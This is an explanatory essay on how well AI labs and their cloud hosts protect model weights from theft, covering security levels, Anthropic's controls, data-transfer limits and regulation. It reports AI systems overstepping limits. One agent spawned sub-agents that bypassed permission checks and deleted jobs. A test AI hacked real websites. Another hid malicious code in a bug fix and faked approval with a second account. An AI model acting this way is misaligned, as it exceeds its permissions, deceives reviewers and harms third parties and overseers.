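Using more hosts makes a lab less dependent on any one of them, but it also gives thieves more places to steal a model from. A lab can ease this conflict by staying able to move a model between hosts without keeping copies at all of them. Anthropic has spent years building software that assigns work to Amazon's, Google's, Nvidia's and AMD's chips across different clouds, according to Forlini. If Claude can run on any of these, Anthropic can credibly threaten to leave a host with poor security, even if that host is currently the only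 one holding its best model.

In the earlier example, keeping the strongest model at two of the four well-defended hosts would cut its yearly risk of theft from 11.5% to 5.9%. The other two could run older or smaller models, which are less valuable to a thief. But customers usually want the strongest model most, so it needs the most chips, possibly more than any single host has. The approach is more practical for a restricted model like Mythos 5 or a model that a lab has not released.

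## How well protected are the hosted labs today?

OpenAI and Anthropic both run their models in hyperscalers' data centres, but the latest assessments suggest that neither lab is well protected against state attackers. If so, hosting alone is not enough to keep those attackers out.

### The December 2026 assessments

On 4 December 2026 the *Financial Times* reported that security reviews had found OpenAI and Anthropic highly vulnerable to government hackers, including China's. *OpenAI and Anthropic 'Highly Vulnerable' to Nation-State Hackers, Security Reviews Warn* (Faisal, 2026) reports that two people familiar with the matter told the newspaper both labs are at or just below SL3. That is at least one level below the security level RAND designed to stop a standard state operation.

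Brianna Rosen, formerly of the National Security Council, has examined both labs' security and said that neither fully meets even SL3. Anne Neuberger, a former deputy national security adviser, thought the labs' spending on security did not match what they say about the dangers of AI. She said they could do a lot more and should be required to (Mehta, 2026, *OpenAI, Anthropic Cybersecurity Gaps Raise Concerns Over China-Backed Hackers*).

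Anthropic objected that RAND had made the assessments without access to the company's internal systems. This is a fair criticism of the exact rating, because an outsider may not know about secret controls or about gaps that only Anthropic's engineers can see. The true level could be higher or lower. Reuters could not verify the newspaper's report.

But Anthropic had already acknowledged in its August risk report that no frontier developer could yet stop state attackers or sophisticated insiders (a term whose meaning is disputed), and it put both outside the scope of its ASL-3 security standard. Anthropic can't know its rivals' security in detail, but it had no reason to understate its own security.

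Anthropic also thinks the industry should have stronger security than this. The blogger thezvi notes in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that the policy recommends SL4 for the industry, including protection against insiders up to the chief executive. Anthropic separates these recommendations from what it promises to do on its own.

### Why has strong hosting not produced a strong result?

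RAND sorted the 38 attacks it identified into nine categories, and a lab needs a defence against all of them. The table shows who controls the main defences when a lab rents machines from a cloud company. These roles follow from the usual division of work between a cloud company and its customer; RAND did not assign them.

| Category of attack | Example | Who controls the defence |
|---|---|---|
| Running unauthorised code | Exploiting a flaw in software | Both: the host patches firmware and the hypervisor, the lab patches its own software |
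| Compromising credentials | Tricking an engineer into giving up a login | Mainly the lab |
| Undermining the access control system | Forging proof of a login | Both, if the lab's staff sign in through the host |
| Bypassing the main security system | Finding a forgotten copy of the weights | Mainly the lab |
| AI-specific attacks | Exploiting a flaw in machine-learning software | Mainly the lab, unless the host runs the model |
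| Intercepting data or reaching isolated networks | Tapping a cable | Mainly the host |
| Unauthorised physical access | Plugging a device into a server | Both: the host guards the data centre, the lab guards its offices and laptops |
| Supply chain attacks | Tampering with a chip or a software library | Both |
| Human intelligence | Bribing or planting an employee | Both |

The host provides most of the protection in only one of the nine categories. The lab provides most of it in three, and in the other five both companies must succeed. Even if no one could break into Amazon's buildings, a spy could still get the weights from an engineer at the lab who is in debt.

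The hosts may also contribute to the security shortfall. Standard cloud hosting is at the lowest level of RAND's scale, and the enclaves in current server processors do not withstand physical attacks. The press accounts do not give separate ratings for each type of attack, so outsiders can't tell how much of the shortfall is due to the labs rather than the hosts.

The ratings show that a lab doesn't reach SL4 just by putting its weights in a hyperscaler's data centre. Hosting may still help, because without the hyperscaler's guards, security chips and monitoring, the labs might be at SL2.

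### Anthropic's half of the work

Anthropic has published more than OpenAI about how it protects weights. *Activating ASL3 protections* mentions more than 100 security controls, and Anthropic's two 2026 risk reports list the same ten as the most notable. The February report describes them in the most detail. They are easiest to understand by following a hypothetical thief who wants to use an engineer's access to steal the weights.

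Suppose the thief sends the engineer a link to a fake login page. The engineer logs in with a hardware key, a small device that works only with the genuine site, so the fake page collects nothing useful. If the thief tries malware, the engineer's laptop blocks any software that Anthropic has not approved. A thief who gets a password anyway can't use it from another computer, because only approved devices can log in to systems that contain weights.

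A thief might steal the digital pass that a computer receives after a successful login. To limit the use of a stolen pass, Anthropic's systems reject sensitive requests from outside approved network locations and require privileged cloud accounts to log in again every hour. If the thief breaks into a less important system, barriers within the network make it harder to reach the weights from there.

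Next, the thief needs permission to read the weights, which a second employee must approve. Storage rules stop the weights being copied outside Anthropic's security perimeter, and limits on outgoing data slow the transfer. Throughout the attack, software searches logs from across the company for unusual behaviour.

These defences are sensible against criminals, and several would also hinder a spy. The hardest case is a hacker who takes control of an engineer's approved laptop while the engineer is logged in. The login key, the device check and the location check would all accept the hacker's requests as the engineer's. Anthropic would then depend on the second employee, the data limits and the monitoring.

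Outsiders can't judge how well the controls work in practice. The security commentary *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* points out that Anthropic redacted its caveats on six of the ten controls and did not say which six. Anthropic has good reasons not to publish a list of weaknesses, but as a result the public list describes what each control should do without all the exceptions.

### How long does it take to copy a model?

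Limits on outgoing data can slow a thief even after they have got past every login. Copying two terabytes of weights would take about 27 minutes at 10 gigabits per second, but about 44 hours at 100 megabits per second.

At the lower speed, copying the model would take 44 hours, which gives the defenders time to notice but does not stop a theft that goes undetected. The thief could cut the time to 11 hours by storing each of the model's weights in a quarter as many bits, and this rougher copy might still work well.

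A site that only answers users could have a much tighter limit, because text is small. If a token takes about four bytes, a site producing a million tokens a second sends out only 32 megabits per second. At that limit, copying the weights would take almost six days, even if the thief used the whole connection.

Training sites are harder to restrict. A lab has to move new weights from where it trains a model to where it runs it, and researchers copy intermediate versions. Both require exceptions to the limit, which a thief will look for. RAND's SL4 calls for limits built into hardware because a hacker with administrator access may be able to turn off a software limit.

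### Failures at the labs

In early 2023 a hacker got into OpenAI's internal messaging system and read an online forum where employees discussed the company's latest technology. The *New York Times* revealed the breach in July 2024. The hacker did not reach the systems where OpenAI builds and stores its models. OpenAI told its staff but not the public or the FBI, because it believed that the hacker was a private individual and had taken no information about customers or partners. A more secure data centre would not have prevented the breach, because the hacker read the secrets in employees' conversations.

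The contractors' misuse of an Anthropic API key in April 2026, which exposed no weights, also bypassed the hosts' defences. Anthropic learned of it from an outside tip, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026). The key had been usable for several weeks by then. Anthropic contained the problem within 90 minutes of the tip.

The response was reassuringly quick, but the discovery came late. Anthropic also found that its outside vendors had given about 50,000 people access to its models through the platforms it uses to collect human feedback. Many vendors screened these people poorly, and Anthropic thought a malicious person could probably have got a job with one of them. Those jobs gave no access to the weights, but a foreign intelligence service that wanted to learn how Anthropic works, or to meet people with better access,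 could have started there.

Labs now have to monitor their AI agents as well as their people. In one case from the August report, an Anthropic employee gave an agent an open-ended task on a group of machines with very sensitive resources. Old instructions led the agent to start other agents that skipped the usual permission checks, and one of them deleted a large number of jobs. Anthropic's monitoring covered neither the employee's use of AI nor the new agents, so the company found out only because the jobs had disappeared. Anthropic has since added controls that would very likely have blocked the agents.

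thezvi (2026), in *Anthropic Risk Report*, mentions a bigger gap. In 141,006 runs of Anthropic's tests, an AI had access to the internet that nobody had intended, and in three incidents it hacked real websites. Anthropic discovered this only when trouble at OpenAI prompted it to review its old records. Nothing suggests that weights were within reach in those tests. But a lab that can miss an open connection in a test environment might miss one somewhere more important.

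### Attackers are getting cheaper

RAND's scale assumes that serious attacks take a lot of people and money. AI is weakening that assumption.

In December 2026 the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, published *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy, our hardest cyber range to date*. A cyber range is a simulated network for practising attacks. This one imitated a company with strong defences and had no deliberately planted way in. Both OpenAI models took over the network without human help in every run they completed, and did original security research along the way. The median cost for GPT-6.2 Astra was $168, so the $10,000 budget of RAND's lone professional would pay for 59 attempts.

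The earlier GPT-5.6 Sol had never succeeded on this range. No model had beaten the Institute's small, weakly defended test network until Claude Mythos Preview did in April.

The test was easier than a real attack in some ways. Nobody was defending the network, and a mistake in the setup gave the models extra access at the start. The Institute had also turned off the models' safeguards, which an ordinary criminal cannot do. But someone who stole GPT-6.2's weights could remove its safeguards and use it to attack other labs, so the first theft might make the next one easier.

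An earlier test by the Institute suggests how an AI might attack a lab through its suppliers. In July 2026 the Institute ran one challenge 122 times on several models with internet access, and in ten runs a model acted against real targets. In the most serious case, the AI, which had picked the wrong target, tried to hide malicious code inside a genuine bug fix for an open-source project, then used a second account to make it look as though someone else had approved the change. Labs use a lot of open-source software, and a hyperscaler does not check everything a lab installs on rented machines.

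Real attackers are using AI too. Anthropic wrote in its *Threat intelligence report September 2026* that AI lets them work faster, attack more widely and spend less. CyberScoop's *AI lets small actors run state-level hacking campaigns, Anthropic report finds* highlights an operation in which Chinese undergraduates used AI to produce exploits. CBS News reported in *3 guys hacked OpenAI using a rival Anthropic model* (2026) that three researchers from Hacktron, a small security firm in India, used Claude to help them break into OpenAI. That is fewer people than the ten professionals in RAND's crime syndicate, though breaking into a lab is easier than stealing its weights.

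The labs can use the same models to find and fix their own flaws, and they get the strongest models first, but it is unclear whether that is enough. In August Anthropic expected models' capabilities to improve faster than its defences. RAND's experts judged what each class of attacker could do in or before 2024, so a lab that met SL3 then might no longer stop the same attackers, even with every control still in place.

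### What would SL4 and SL5 still take?

Several kinds of company share the remaining work, and no lab could finish it by changing hosts. Rosen listed three improvements: isolating systems from outside networks, controlling the supply chain more tightly and restricting employees' access to sensitive information. She warned that these could slow model development.

The lab would have to do most of the isolating and restricting. It would need to find every copy of its weights, delete most of them and move the rest to a few guarded systems. Researchers who now work with weights directly would have to use programs that let them run experiments without copying anything. For SL5, the lab would also have to keep weights on a completely isolated network except when serving users.

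Even if the equipment were free, stricter access would slow a lab's research. If it made research 10% slower (an invented figure), the lab would fall more than a month behind in a year compared with a rival that had not made the change. That helps explain why Anthropic recommends SL4 for everyone but does not promise to meet it alone, and it is the best argument for Neuberger's view that the labs should have no choice.

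Chipmakers would have to supply enclaves that resist physical attack, which Intel's and AMD's current ones do not. The host would have to install that hardware and the physical limits on outgoing data, and show that nobody had tampered with either before delivery.

The labs need a government's help with some security work. Rosen thought they would benefit from classified assessments of the threats they face and from specialised government expertise. A government can also investigate a job applicant's foreign ties much more thoroughly than an employer can. This help matters because states already target big technology companies the same way they target other countries, according to the head of Strider, a firm that studies state espionage, whom Constantin cites.

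A lab therefore needs a hyperscaler for some of the security work only if it rents its machines from one. Another host could install the same enclaves and data limits if chipmakers sold them to it. Neither kind of host could do the lab's share.

### Who may inspect a host?

To verify a lab's claim of SL4 protection, someone would have to check its host as well as the lab's own offices. Most of the new rules for AI apply to the companies that develop models, so inspectors have clear authority to inspect the lab but not the data centre it rents.

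California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish safety frameworks and report critical safety incidents within 15 days. As passed, it counts a theft of weights as such an incident only if someone dies or is injured as a result, so a spy could steal a model without the developer having to report it. From January 2027, New York's RAISE Act will require reports within 72 hours. Illinois goes furthest on inspection. Its law requires annual independent audits of large frontier developers starting in 2028, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026).

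The EU's AI Act lets the European Commission evaluate general-purpose models and fine the companies that provide them. A separate cybersecurity law, the NIS2 directive, does cover hosts, and lets national authorities inspect large cloud companies on site and order security audits. These powers apply to cloud services in Europe generally, and the directive sets no standard for protecting model weights. They would be little help in protecting data centres in the United States.

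The outside audits agreed under the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments from September 2026, also leave out Amazon and Microsoft, the two hyperscalers that host both labs. Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026) that six companies had agreed to hire auditors by 31 December: Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX. Google and SpaceX both host Anthropic's models, so the auditors may see some data centres. Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are due by 31 January 2027 and could still require a lab to produce evidence from its hosts.

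Anthropic's policy provides for outside reviews of its risk reports. Its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that oversees the company, could have requested one for the August report but did not. thezvi thought the trust should at least request one next time. An outside reviewer could examine Anthropic's records and ask how the company had checked its hosts, but would need Amazon's permission to open a server in Amazon's building.

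In June 2026 Anthropic proposed a stronger system for the United States, in which developers would answer to a government agency that could act on their test results (Anthropic, 2026). This proposal also puts the obligations on developers, whereas Microsoft's 2023 idea of licensing data centres would have applied directly to hosts. Without such licensing, a lab that wants an independent inspection of its American host has to negotiate one in its contract.
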